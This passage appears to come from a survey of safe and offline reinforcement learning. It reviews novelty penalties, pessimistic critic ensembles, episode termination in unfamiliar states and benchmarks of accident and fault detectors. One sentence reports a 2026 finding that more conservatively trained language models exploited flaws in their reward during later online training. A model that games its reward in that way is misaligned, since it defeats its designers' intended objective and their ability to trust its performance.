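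The error also spreads to earlier states. Q-learning, a standard method, computes its target from the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. With γ = 0.9, the corridor before the junction therefore gets a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 4.5. If the output for the right exit had been −8, the error would not have affected the corridor's value. Taking the maximum over actions favours overestimates, and a robot with many possible movements will nearly always have some unrecorded action whose value is too high.

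The effect can be severe. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, on 18 fixed datasets from simulated walking and running robots. SAC averaged 16 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, while copying the recorded actions averaged 50.

### Subtracting a novelty bonus

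The obvious remedy is to subtract a novelty bonus, b(s, a), from the reward of each recorded step. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, explain why this fails. Every recorded step is familiar, so its bonus is close to 0 and the corridor's target stays at 7.2. The penalty has to apply to the next action, which may be missing from the record:

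target = r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. If the bonus is 0 for the left exit and 6 for the right one, the penalized values are 5 and 2, and the target returns to 4.5. A bonus of 2 for the right exit would have been too small, since 8 − 2 is still more than 5. The method therefore works only if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the overestimates.

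Rezaeifar and colleagues calculated their bonus from the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each action and then reconstructs it using the state. This error was mostly higher for random, shuffled or noisy actions than for recorded ones. They rejected random network distillation, which measures novelty by how badly one network predicts another's output, because its errors hardly differed between recorded and altered actions.

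*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and got the opposite result. Random network distillation separated the two kinds of action about as well as an ensemble of 25 value functions. In the earlier team's code, the copying network had two fewer layers than the network it had to copy, which may have kept it from matching even familiar inputs. The earlier team did not list its final settings, so the cause is uncertain.

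Even so, the first policies that Nikulin and colleagues trained with this penalty were poor. To find out why, they removed the value function and trained a policy only to minimise the penalty. This should have made the policy copy the recorded actions, but the penalty stayed high and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones. The penalty was higher for unfamiliar actions, but following its slope did not bring the policy back to familiar ones. They solved this by changing how the fixed network combines its inputs, so that the state scales and shifts features computed from the action. An alarm would not need this change, because it only has to distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones.

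*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses one such novelty measure as a bonus in online learning and as a penalty in offline learning. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts states and actions into learned categories and bases the penalty on how often each category appears in the dataset, rather than on the copying error.

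### Pessimistic ensembles

Another way to penalize unfamiliar actions is to train several critics and use their lowest estimate. Many standard agents already do this with two critics. The lower estimate equals the mean of the two minus half the gap between them, and *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, treats that half-gap as a rough measure of uncertainty.

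An and colleagues increased the number of critics from 2 to N and called the method SAC-N. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about m − cσ, where c is roughly 0.6 for 2 critics, 1.5 for 10 and 3 for 500. Going from 10 critics to 500 therefore only doubles the amount subtracted from the mean.

In the earlier example, four critics valued the unseen trap at 12, 8, 2 and −2, while its true value was −100. Even the lowest estimate is far too high, but an agent that uses it will avoid the trap if a familiar alternative is worth 5. The lowest estimate doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it falls below the value of a familiar action. The agent would also turn down an unseen windfall with the same four estimates.

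On one dataset, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues found that performance fell when the critics' values had similar slopes. Suppose two critics both give a recorded action a value of 5, and both values rise by 3 one unit away from it. Both critics then give 8, so taking the lower value deducts nothing. If the second critic's value falls by 3 instead, the critics give 8 and 2, and the lower value is 2.

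The paper's second method, EDAC, adds a training term that pushes the critics' slopes apart. It needed fewer than 50 critics on tasks where SAC-N needed 200 to 500, and it scored slightly higher on average. The difference in scores was larger with little data. With 5,000 recorded steps of people handling a pen, SAC-N scored 10 and EDAC scored 52.

SAC-N and EDAC both train all critics on one shared target, a practice that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticize. Their own method gives each critic an independent target and trains the policy to maximize the mean estimate minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. On the walking and running tasks, a shared minimum did as well as independent targets with 4 critics. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while the independent version held steady. That drop is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' finding that more critics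 helped on similar tasks. Nikulin and colleagues could not get a score above zero from either SAC-N or EDAC in the harder maze tasks, which supports the case for independent targets.

Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a second penalty that directly lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones, especially when the record contained only expert behavior. They believe critics cannot make accurate predictions about poor actions without any examples of them. This is a problem for safety because records from careful operators contain few mistakes.

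*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) tests whether disagreement tracks value error. The researchers took 128 state-action pairs from a puzzle task and changed the actions in six steps from recorded to random. At each step they measured error by comparing the mean of two critics with the average return from 64 simulated runs. The rank correlation between average disagreement and average error was 0.943, which means that only one neighboring pair of the six points was out of order. Because each point averages over many actions, the result does not show how reliably disagreement would flag a single bad action.

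Large ensembles may not be necessary. *UNIQ* (2026) cites evidence that a carefully tuned method with two critics can match or beat EDAC. It trains critics at different levels of optimism to estimate uncertainty from both ignorance and chance, and uses its computation to calibrate the penalty instead of adding critics. But calibration is also difficult because, as *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, each new value estimate depends on earlier pessimistic ones, so the uncertainty of that estimate is hard to quantify.

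### Ending the episode in unknown territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use forward models instead of critics. They train four models on the record and let the agent practice inside the learned simulation. For each state and action, they measure the largest distance between any two models' predictions:

disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulation moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering HALT has a value of −100. The agent can still try actions missing from the record, provided the models' predictions of the outcome are similar.

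Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's value in this pessimistic simulation can exceed its real value. If the starting states are known, the limit is 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and α is the largest error in the model's probabilities within known territory. This limit is very loose. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, it is 198, while all possible values lie between −100 and 100. The proof also assumes a detector that guarantees the model's accuracy, whereas the practical version relies on disagreement among four models and misses errors they all share.

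In the experiments, simulated values followed real ones closely and never substantially exceeded them. Learning was stable with the HALT state. Without it, the agent at first did about as well as earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred updates as the policy exploited the model's errors.

The method's performance depends heavily on the recorded data. A simulated four-legged robot earned 3,663 points with data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this problem in general, because if the best policy visits states missing from the data, there are environments in which every offline method falls short of that policy by a calculable amount.

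*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a related method, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of ending the episode. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends the episode but drops the large negative reward, so the agent earns nothing more. This deters the agent only if it could otherwise expect positive rewards. In a task where the agent loses a point at every step, ending the episode early would be attractive.

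### What the scores show about safety

The table compares these methods with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common baseline that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. All scores come from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, and are scaled so that 0 is random performance and 100 is expert performance. The tasks and data versions differ between rows, so each score is best compared with the CQL score in its own row.

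| Method | Source | Tasks | Score | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder penalty | Rezaeifar and colleagues | 12 walking and running | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| HALT state | Kidambi and colleagues | 12 walking and running | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| SAC-N | An and colleagues | 18 walking and running | 84.5 | 73.7 |
| EDAC | An and colleagues | 18 walking and running | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Random network distillation | Nikulin and colleagues | 18 walking and running | 85.2 | 73.6 |
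| Random network distillation | Nikulin and colleagues | 6 mazes | 76.6 | 50.6 |
| Independent targets | Ghasemipour and colleagues | 6 mazes | 83.6 | 50.6 |

The scores are good evidence that penalizing unfamiliar actions prevents a value function's overestimates from ruining a policy. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because they measure average reward. Some accidents lower the score, since a walking robot that falls stops collecting reward. But an average of 90 could come from a robot that always scores 90, or from one that scores 100 on nine attempts and falls at the start of the tenth. In one maze, random network distillation averaged 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 across four training runs, so some of the trained policies were far worse than the average.

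The scores also don't reflect the risk of tuning. Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each dataset, and on the walking and running tasks the best weight ranged from 0.1 to 25. They estimate that satisfactory results require trying at least five trained policies in the live environment. These trials are harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital they could be the most dangerous part of the process.

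A novelty penalty also doesn't discourage familiar dangers. If the recorded drivers regularly ran red lights, only the reward could discourage the agent from doing the same. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates harm directly and pessimistically. It trains several critics to predict future safety costs and uses the highest prediction to decide whether an action is safe, so one low estimate alone can't let a dangerous action through. The paper presents this as a heuristic, without a guarantee.

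Pessimism may not last if learning continues after deployment. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) points out that overriding pessimism to let the agent explore brings back the risk of catastrophe. The paper proposes training the exploratory behavior offline too, so that engineers can test it before the agent uses it. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of language models made them exploit flaws in their reward more during later online training.

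### Minimizing surprise during live learning

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, apply caution to agents that learn by acting, and their tests do count accidents. The agent's reward for reaching a state s is

reward = log p(s)

where p is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. A state with probability 0.5 earns −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.6. Surprise here means that a state is unusual, whether or not a forward model could have predicted it. The agent also receives the current settings of p as an input, so it can learn to accept some surprise now in order to make later states more familiar.

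This reward produced protective behavior in several simulated worlds. In Tetris, where a neglected board fills with new arrangements of blocks, the agent learned to clear rows and stopped losing, doing as well as an agent explicitly penalized for losing. In two shooting games based on Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. The humanoid also fell less often from a moving treadmill and from a pedestal where objects hit it. Agents that sought novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

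The standard objection to penalising surprise is that the agent could stay in a dark room. Berseth and colleagues agree that this is a problem in static worlds, but argue that in many realistic environments, weather, other agents and physical disturbances create surprises even if the agent does nothing, so it has to act to keep its surroundings predictable.

Berseth and colleagues tested whether an environment is unstable in this sense by measuring how varied the states are under a random policy, a novelty-seeking policy and a surprise-minimizing policy. In an unstable environment, the novelty seeker encounters only slightly more varied states than the random policy, while the surprise minimizer encounters much less varied ones. Their Tetris and Doom environments passed this test, as did the Atari games Assault and Space Invaders. Most Atari games did not, and they expected their method to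 do poorly in those games.

In another of their tests, enemies chased the agent through a house, and its only refuge was a quiet room behind doors that moved between episodes. Rewarding the agent only for avoiding surprise did not make it explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for much less later.

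*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes agents that failed a task because they avoided penalties. They had to find a hidden path, and each step off it brought a small penalty. They stopped making these missteps but never reached the goal, and instead moved around on squares already found to be safe until time ran out. This is the equivalent of staying in a dark room, although the agents were avoiding a penalty rather than surprise. The critic's training error approached zero, so an alarm based on the TD error would not have gone off. Two kinds of novelty bonus raised the success rate of two of the network designs from 0 to between 55 and 60 percent.

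Adding a task reward to surprise minimization gives the agent a reason to leave a room where nothing surprising happens. Berseth and colleagues found that this combination sped up learning and reduced falls in a walking task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that, in a simulation of energy pricing, a surprise-minimizing reward with a weight of 0.12 led to steadier energy use.

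### A proof that pessimism can prevent unprecedented events

The methods so far penalize states or actions unlike the agent's data. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead describe an idealized agent that plans for the worst of the plausible worlds. The agent gives each world model a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

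Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and β is 0.95. The agent considers only the first two. A bold plan is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while a cautious plan is worth 0.6 and 0.5. The agent picks the cautious plan because its worst case is better. An agent that maximized the average would pick the bold one.

The agent can also let a mentor, such as a person, make a decision. It does this when the mentor's way of acting might be worth sufficiently more than the agent's own pessimistic plan, or when all the agent's plans have a worst-case value of zero.

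Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, this agent will probably never be the one to cause a given event for the first time. The proof has four steps:

1. For any event that has never happened, imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until the event occurs and then pays zero reward forever.
2. While the event has not happened, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the twin. Its probability remains a fixed fraction of the real world's.
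3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers.
4. Any plan that would cause the event immediately therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at or below 1 percent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting a mentor act first can relax this requirement by making the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

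The argument assumes that the real world is among the agent's models and that a computation within set limits can recognize the event from the history. It also assumes that real rewards always stay above zero, so that the twin's reward of zero is worse than any the agent will actually receive. The guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, so preventing a catastrophe also requires a mentor who won't cause one. The guarantee does not protect against harmful events that have already happened.

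Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent's performance eventually at least matches its mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent will pick heads more than half the time in the long run.

But these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent will depend on its mentor. The agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models. And the guarantee applies to useful events as well as harmful ones, so the agent may also leave a beneficial discovery to the mentor.

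Like the twin world, the HALT state in MOReL assigns a terrible outcome to something the agent has never seen, but MOReL applies this penalty only where its four models disagree. If all four predict a corridor where there is a stairwell, the simulated robot drives on without penalty. Cohen and Hutter's models would still include the twin world, because its inclusion does not depend on disagreement.

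## Simulation tests of whether the signals predict accidents and unfamiliar conditions

Researchers test danger alarms in simulation, where they know what went wrong and when. Some tests check whether the alarm comes before an accident, and others check whether it detects a change in conditions, such as a sensor failure. Studies often treat the second kind of test as a substitute for the first, although unfamiliar conditions can be harmless and accidents can also happen in familiar ones.

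### Warnings before a fall into lava

Kenton and colleagues directly tested whether the signals predict accidents. Their simpler setting was a 5-by-5 maze with one goal square, worth +1, and one lava square, worth −1. An agent trained on a fixed set of mazes and then had one attempt at each new maze. They counted stepping on lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as a harmless failure.

A single deep Q-network stepped on lava in some new mazes, even after training on 1,000 other mazes. Averaging the values of nine separately trained networks made this less common. In one example, one network rated moving left into the lava highest, but the average favored a different move. Averaging improves the choice of action but doesn't raise an alarm, so this result does not test whether disagreement among the networks can warn of danger.

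The alarm test used the video game CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately on the same 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices of action did not significantly reduce falls on new levels. They then used the five agents' value functions to calculate an alarm score,

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the mean of the five values, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. Take α = −1 and β = 1, so that a higher score means more danger. If all five values are 4, the score is −4. If one of them drops to −4, the mean falls to 2.4, the standard deviation rises to 3.2, and the score becomes 0.8.

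The combined agent ran once on each of 1,000 new levels to test whether the score predicted a fall within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For one-step predictions with agents trained on 10 levels, the ROC curve was better when the score included the spread than when it used the mean alone. The spread helped less with longer warnings or after training on more levels. With either score, falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten steps ahead.

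The spread therefore helped most one step before the lava, when a warning is least useful because the agent is usually already in mid-air and cannot save itself. An alarm that went off only during falls could have an excellent AUROC for one-step warnings without preventing any falls.

The mean is also ambiguous in this game because the agent loses 5 points whether it falls into lava or runs out of time, so a low value can mean that the agent is stuck rather than in danger. The uncertainty bands around the curves come from resampling the same 1,000 runs, so they do not show how much the result would change with five newly trained agents.

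### Learning from recorded accidents

If accidents are on record, a network can learn to predict them directly. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* does this with a second value function that is separate from the reward. An agent can learn this function from a signal that is 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected sum of this signal is the probability of an accident under the current policy. The algorithm then weighs this risk against the ordinary value. The paper applies it to a feed tank with random inflows, upstream of a distillation column.

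This kind of predictor handles three of the four states in the earlier example correctly. After enough experience, it assigns a risk of 1 to the known cliff, where the TD error is 0, and a risk of 0 to the lottery and the windfall, where the TD errors are large. It has no data from the unseen trap, so its output there depends on how it generalizes from other states.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, predict accidents over a fixed number of steps. They were concerned that agents forget. Once an agent has learned to avoid an accident, its recent experience no longer contains any, and its network can drift back to the policy that caused them. Their remedy works as follows:

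1. When an accident happens, store the last k states before it in a "danger" memory. Store the earlier states of that episode in a "safe" memory.
2. Train a separate network, the fear model F, on equal numbers of states from the two memories to tell them apart.
3. Subtract λF(s′) from the target for the Q-function, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Accidents are rare enough for the danger memory to keep all of them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the penalty from a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.005 per step.

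On two simple control problems, agents with the fear model learned to avoid accidents indefinitely, while ordinary deep Q-networks kept repeating them. In the Atari game Asteroids, where Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as an accident, the fear model led to fewer accidents and a higher score. They also found that if k is too small, the fear model reacts only in states where the accident is already inevitable, and the penalty does not seem to help. The one-step warning in CoinRun has the same problem.

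Half of F's training data come from danger states, so an engineer who wanted to use F as an alarm would have to correct for this. If only 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous in practice, a state with F = 0.9 has a danger probability of about 0.9 percent, because the odds of 9 to 1 have to be multiplied by the actual odds of danger, 1 to 999.

Kenton and colleagues tried a third version in their mazes. During training, they recorded each state and action and whether the action led straight into lava, then trained a classifier on these records. In a new maze, the classifier checked the agent's preferred action and blocked it if the predicted probability of a catastrophe was too high. The agent then tried its next best action, and the attempt ended if every action failed the check.

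The classifier reduced catastrophes compared with a single Q-network. But with more than 100 training mazes, the agent solved fewer new mazes than without it, possibly because of too many false alarms. The lava in these mazes is always exactly one step away from the mistake, which suits the method unusually well. Kenton and colleagues note that such a blocker cannot help when an accident becomes unavoidable many steps before it happens.

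All three predictors need accidents to learn from. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* avoids this need by using distance from past experience instead of the probability of an accident. The agent stores the states it has seen while following a safe but imperfect controller. A new state has a risk of 0 if a stored state lies within a set distance and 1 otherwise. When the risk is 1, the safe controller takes over. The method assumes that every error state lies outside the stored region, which is reasonable only if the stored states come from a controller that never crashes.

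### Falling back on a simpler policy

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared value disagreement with other signals by measuring what happened when a system acted on them. They used Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the picture quality of each four-second piece of a streamed video. Its reward rises with picture quality and falls with interruptions and abrupt changes in quality. When a signal triggered an alarm, control switched from Pensieve to a simple rule based on how much video the player had buffered.

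They compared three signals:

- *State novelty*: a standard outlier detector, trained on recent network speeds, reports whether the latest speeds look unusual.
- *Policy disagreement*: five agents trained from different starting weights propose actions, and the signal measures how far their proposals differ.
- *Value disagreement*: five value functions, all trained on the behavior of one agent, estimate the value of the current state, and the signal measures how far their estimates differ.

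Rotman and colleagues set the alarm thresholds so that all three systems performed equally well when test conditions matched training. In those conditions, all three did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve without an alarm.

The tests used six sets of network data, two from real mobile networks and four artificial, which gave 30 combinations where the training and test data came from different sets. In these combinations, Pensieve without an alarm usually did worse than the simple rule, and sometimes worse than picking the video quality at random. All three alarms improved its worst, average and median performance.

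Of the three signals, policy disagreement had a slightly better median than the other two but a far lower minimum, and its average was worse than random choice. State novelty had the best minimum and average, and value disagreement had the best maximum. Rotman and colleagues explain that the novelty detector takes control from Pensieve whenever conditions look unusual, while value disagreement lets Pensieve continue if the value functions still agree. Continuing can earn more reward, but it is a mistake when the value functions share the same error.

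The researchers suspect that policy disagreement did badly because five agents can learn five different good policies. The agents then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold has to be set higher, which makes disagreement caused by real changes harder to detect. A similar problem may have affected the CoinRun test, whose five value functions came from agents with different policies. Some of the spread in their values may have reflected real differences in how well each agent would do from the same state.

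At each step, Rotman and colleagues discarded the two of the five value functions' outputs that were furthest from the average. If only two value functions responded to a hazard, this could remove both of their outputs. The alarm then depended on how much the disagreement among the remaining outputs varied over the last five steps, not on its size. A disagreement that jumped to a high level and stayed there would therefore stop contributing to the alarm after a few steps.

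The outlier detector used for novelty detection also trained much faster, taking less than eight seconds, while each value function took about four hours. For this application, a signal that used neither rewards nor values was at least as safe as value disagreement.

### Eight detectors and nine faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a larger comparison of ways to detect changed conditions. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights by one trained agent in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight sensor readings and four engine commands. They then introduced each of nine faults at step 166 of 20 further flights, which lasted up to 500 steps. A good detector should give higher scores after the fault begins.

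Each score was compared with the score at the same step of a matching flight without the fault, because many scores rise during normal flights. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 at separating steps before the fault from steps after it in the same flight. In the matched comparison its AUROC was 0.539, so it had mostly been detecting the passage of time.

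The table shows the best result that any of the eight detectors achieved for each fault.

| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to the readings | 0.999 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 |
| Some readings replaced by zero | 0.998 |
| All readings shifted and more variable | 0.997 |
| Movements magnified | 0.927 |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 |
| Movements magnified little by little | 0.869 |
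| Readings delayed | 0.697 |
| Movements magnified only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Two of the eight detectors use ensembles of forward models, which Mittag and colleagues call transition models. One measures how much the models disagree, and the other measures their error. For the error score, each model draws several possible next states, and the detector takes the squared distance from the true next state to the nearest draw. When outcomes vary randomly, the draws are spread out and one is likely to land near the true outcome, so familiar randomness should raise this score less than it would raise an ordinary prediction error.

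Averaged over the nine faults, the AUROC was 0.720 for disagreement and 0.874 for transition-model error. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of the steps after a fault, disagreement also flagged 64.2 percent of the matching normal steps, and transition-model error flagged 37.8 percent.

An agent can calculate disagreement before it acts, but this signal is at a disadvantage in the test because it does not take the result of the action into account. Suppose the lander's movements suddenly double in size. In a familiar state, the models still agree on a prediction, which is now wrong, and their disagreement stays low until the lander drifts into unfamiliar states. The change is visible in the prediction error after one step.

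Transition-model error ranked steps well but was much slower than disagreement to raise an alarm. With the thresholds that Mittag and colleagues set from normal flights, it took 272 steps on average out of a possible 334, compared with 132 for disagreement. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, and most errors after a fault stayed below that level for a long time.

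None of the eight detectors uses the agent's value function, so the results cannot show whether value disagreement or TD error would have done better or worse. They also do not show whether any detector predicts accidents, because an alarm at any step after a fault starts counts as correct, whether or not the lander was in danger. For five of the faults, Mittag and colleagues recorded a normal flight and altered the readings afterwards. The agent never reacted to those faults, so they could not have caused a crash.

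### Cheaper statistics and better models

Detectors do not always need a learned model. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the detector DEXTER, which calculates 794 statistics for each sensor over a short window and scores how unusual they are. The paper also argues for testing detectors with noise that is correlated over time, as many real faults are, instead of independent noise at each step.

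*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced the 794 statistics to two. For each sensor, its detector uses the average of the last ten readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the other nine. The average responds to a lasting shift in level, and the similarity responds to a change in the pattern from one reading to the next. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for transition-model error and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

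The next table averages the AUROCs they report for three groups of tests in simple simulated control tasks.

| Change | Number of tests | Transition-model error | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the readings | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the environment itself | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Altered actions, body mass or outside forces | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

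The two statistics did best on correlated noise. The averages in the last row don't show a large difference on Reacher, a task with a simulated arm. On four of its five severe changes, transition-model error scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. A model of how actions affect the arm is useful when that relationship changes a lot.

Aljaafari and colleagues compared steps before and after the change within the same episode, so some of their scores may partly reflect the drift that Mittag and colleagues found. They also tuned one setting of their own detector on 100 extra episodes.

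In a follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) addressed the drift and the reliance on a single agent. They tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. They chose the strength of each fault before looking at any detector's results. Four faults met their conditions in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator.

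The new detector trains one model to predict the next state and another to infer the current state from the next one. It compares how well the two models explain each step. "Irreversibility" here is a statistical property of the data and does not mean that the agent cannot return to its previous state.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
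| Forward and backward models compared | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| Transition-model error, ensemble | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| Transition-model error, single model | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46.4 |
| Transition-model disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53.1 |

Removing the backward model did not significantly change the AUROC or the false-positive rate, and it made the alarm sound about two steps sooner. Most of the gain came from how Mittag and colleagues processed the score. Measuring how far the score was from its normal level at that step of an episode raised the AUROC by 0.009. Averaging the score over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by about four steps. The same processing could be applied to TD errors, but their study did not include TD errors.

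Disagreement did better here than in the LunarLander benchmark partly because the four shared faults exclude the hardest ones, which Mittag and colleagues report separately. When they magnified the lander's movements, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.536, barely above chance, while the ensemble's transition-model error had 0.790. In Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, the same fault gave 0.587 for disagreement and 0.868 for the error of a single model. These results fit the explanation that disagreement misses changes in how actions work as long as the states look familiar.

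In one of their checks, they changed the rewards but left the states and actions as they were. None of the fifteen detectors uses rewards, so their scores did not change. The AUROC of a simple detector that added up unusual rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change became stronger. A TD error includes the reward and would respond too, but this result suggests that a detector might not need a value function to detect changes in reward.

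### An alarm built on the TD error

Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, used the TD error itself to detect changed conditions. Their agents control a mobile radio network that has no central station. Each radio, or node, decides where to forward data packets and receives a reward based on the acknowledgments that come back, with a penalty if none arrives. Each node can therefore keep calculating its own TD error after deployment.

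A single large TD error may be due to chance, so their alarm accumulates evidence over time:

1. Record the TD errors of trained agents under normal conditions.
2. For each new TD error, measure its distance from the nearest recorded ones. Calculate p, the share of normal TD errors that are at least as far from their neighbors.
3. Add log(a/p) to a running score, where a is the cutoff for an unusual error. If the score falls below 0, reset it to 0.
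4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

With a = 0.05 and natural logarithms, an unusual error with p = 0.01 adds 1.6 to the score, and an ordinary error with p = 0.5 subtracts 2.3. One ordinary error therefore cancels the unusual error before it, while four unusual errors in a row bring the score to 6.4.

Yahja and colleagues trained their agents in 12-node networks without interference. In one test, they placed a jammer near a transmitting node to stop the node from receiving acknowledgments. In another, they enlarged the network to 50 nodes. In both tests, the TD errors shifted persistently and the score rose.

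Comparing errors with a record of normal operation solves the lottery problem described earlier. If the lottery was part of normal operation, its errors of +10 and −10 would already be in the record and would not set off the alarm. But the record contains only the sizes and signs of the errors, not the states where they occurred, so an error of −10 at the edge of a cliff would look normal too. The method also cannot detect the unseen trap, where the TD error is zero until it is too late.

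The jamming test favors the TD error because the jammer blocks the acknowledgments that determine the reward. Counting missing acknowledgments might have detected the jamming just as well. To show that the value function adds something, a test would need a change that lowers the next state's value before affecting the reward. The test also covered changed conditions rather than accidents, although a jammed network performs worse.

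### How many alarms would be real

As the first section explained, most alarms can be false when dangerous moments are rare. The calculation below uses the false-positive rates above to show roughly how large this effect could be. It is only an illustration, because those benchmark rates describe faults rather than dangers.

Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous and that an alarm has the same detection and false-alarm rates as transition-model disagreement in the LunarLander benchmark. In a million steps, the alarm would catch 950 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. It would also go off on 64.2 percent of the 999,000 harmless steps, which is about 641,000 false alarms. Only about 0.15 percent of all its alarms would be correct.

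| Signal | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Transition-model disagreement, nine faults | 0.642 | 0.15% |
| Transition-model error, nine faults | 0.378 | 0.25% |
| Forward and backward models compared, four faults | 0.128 | 0.74% |

More than 99 out of 100 alarms from even the best detector in the six-environment study would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent. Mittag and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates by setting the threshold from the scores of the faulty flights, which an engineer cannot do for a hazard that nobody has recorded.

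A designer can instead accept a lower detection rate. In the six-environment study, most detectors had thresholds that flagged about 5 percent of normal steps, which is still about 25 false alarms in a normal flight of 500 steps.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms. Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector handed over control only after three unusual results in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 5 percent of steps, a run of three would begin at about 1 step in 8,000. In practice, prediction errors tend to come in runs, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also works only for problems that last, such as a jammed radio or a failed sensor. In CoinRun, an agent that waited for three alarms before stopping could already be in the air above the lava.

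## Evidence from robots, including robots run by large models

Robots' motors can wear out, their sensors can freeze, and their crashes are expensive. Early work on small mobile robots tracked the prediction errors of value functions directly. Recent work on robots run by large pretrained models mostly uses low predicted values as the warning sign and uses prediction errors only for training.

### Unexpected errors in sensor predictions

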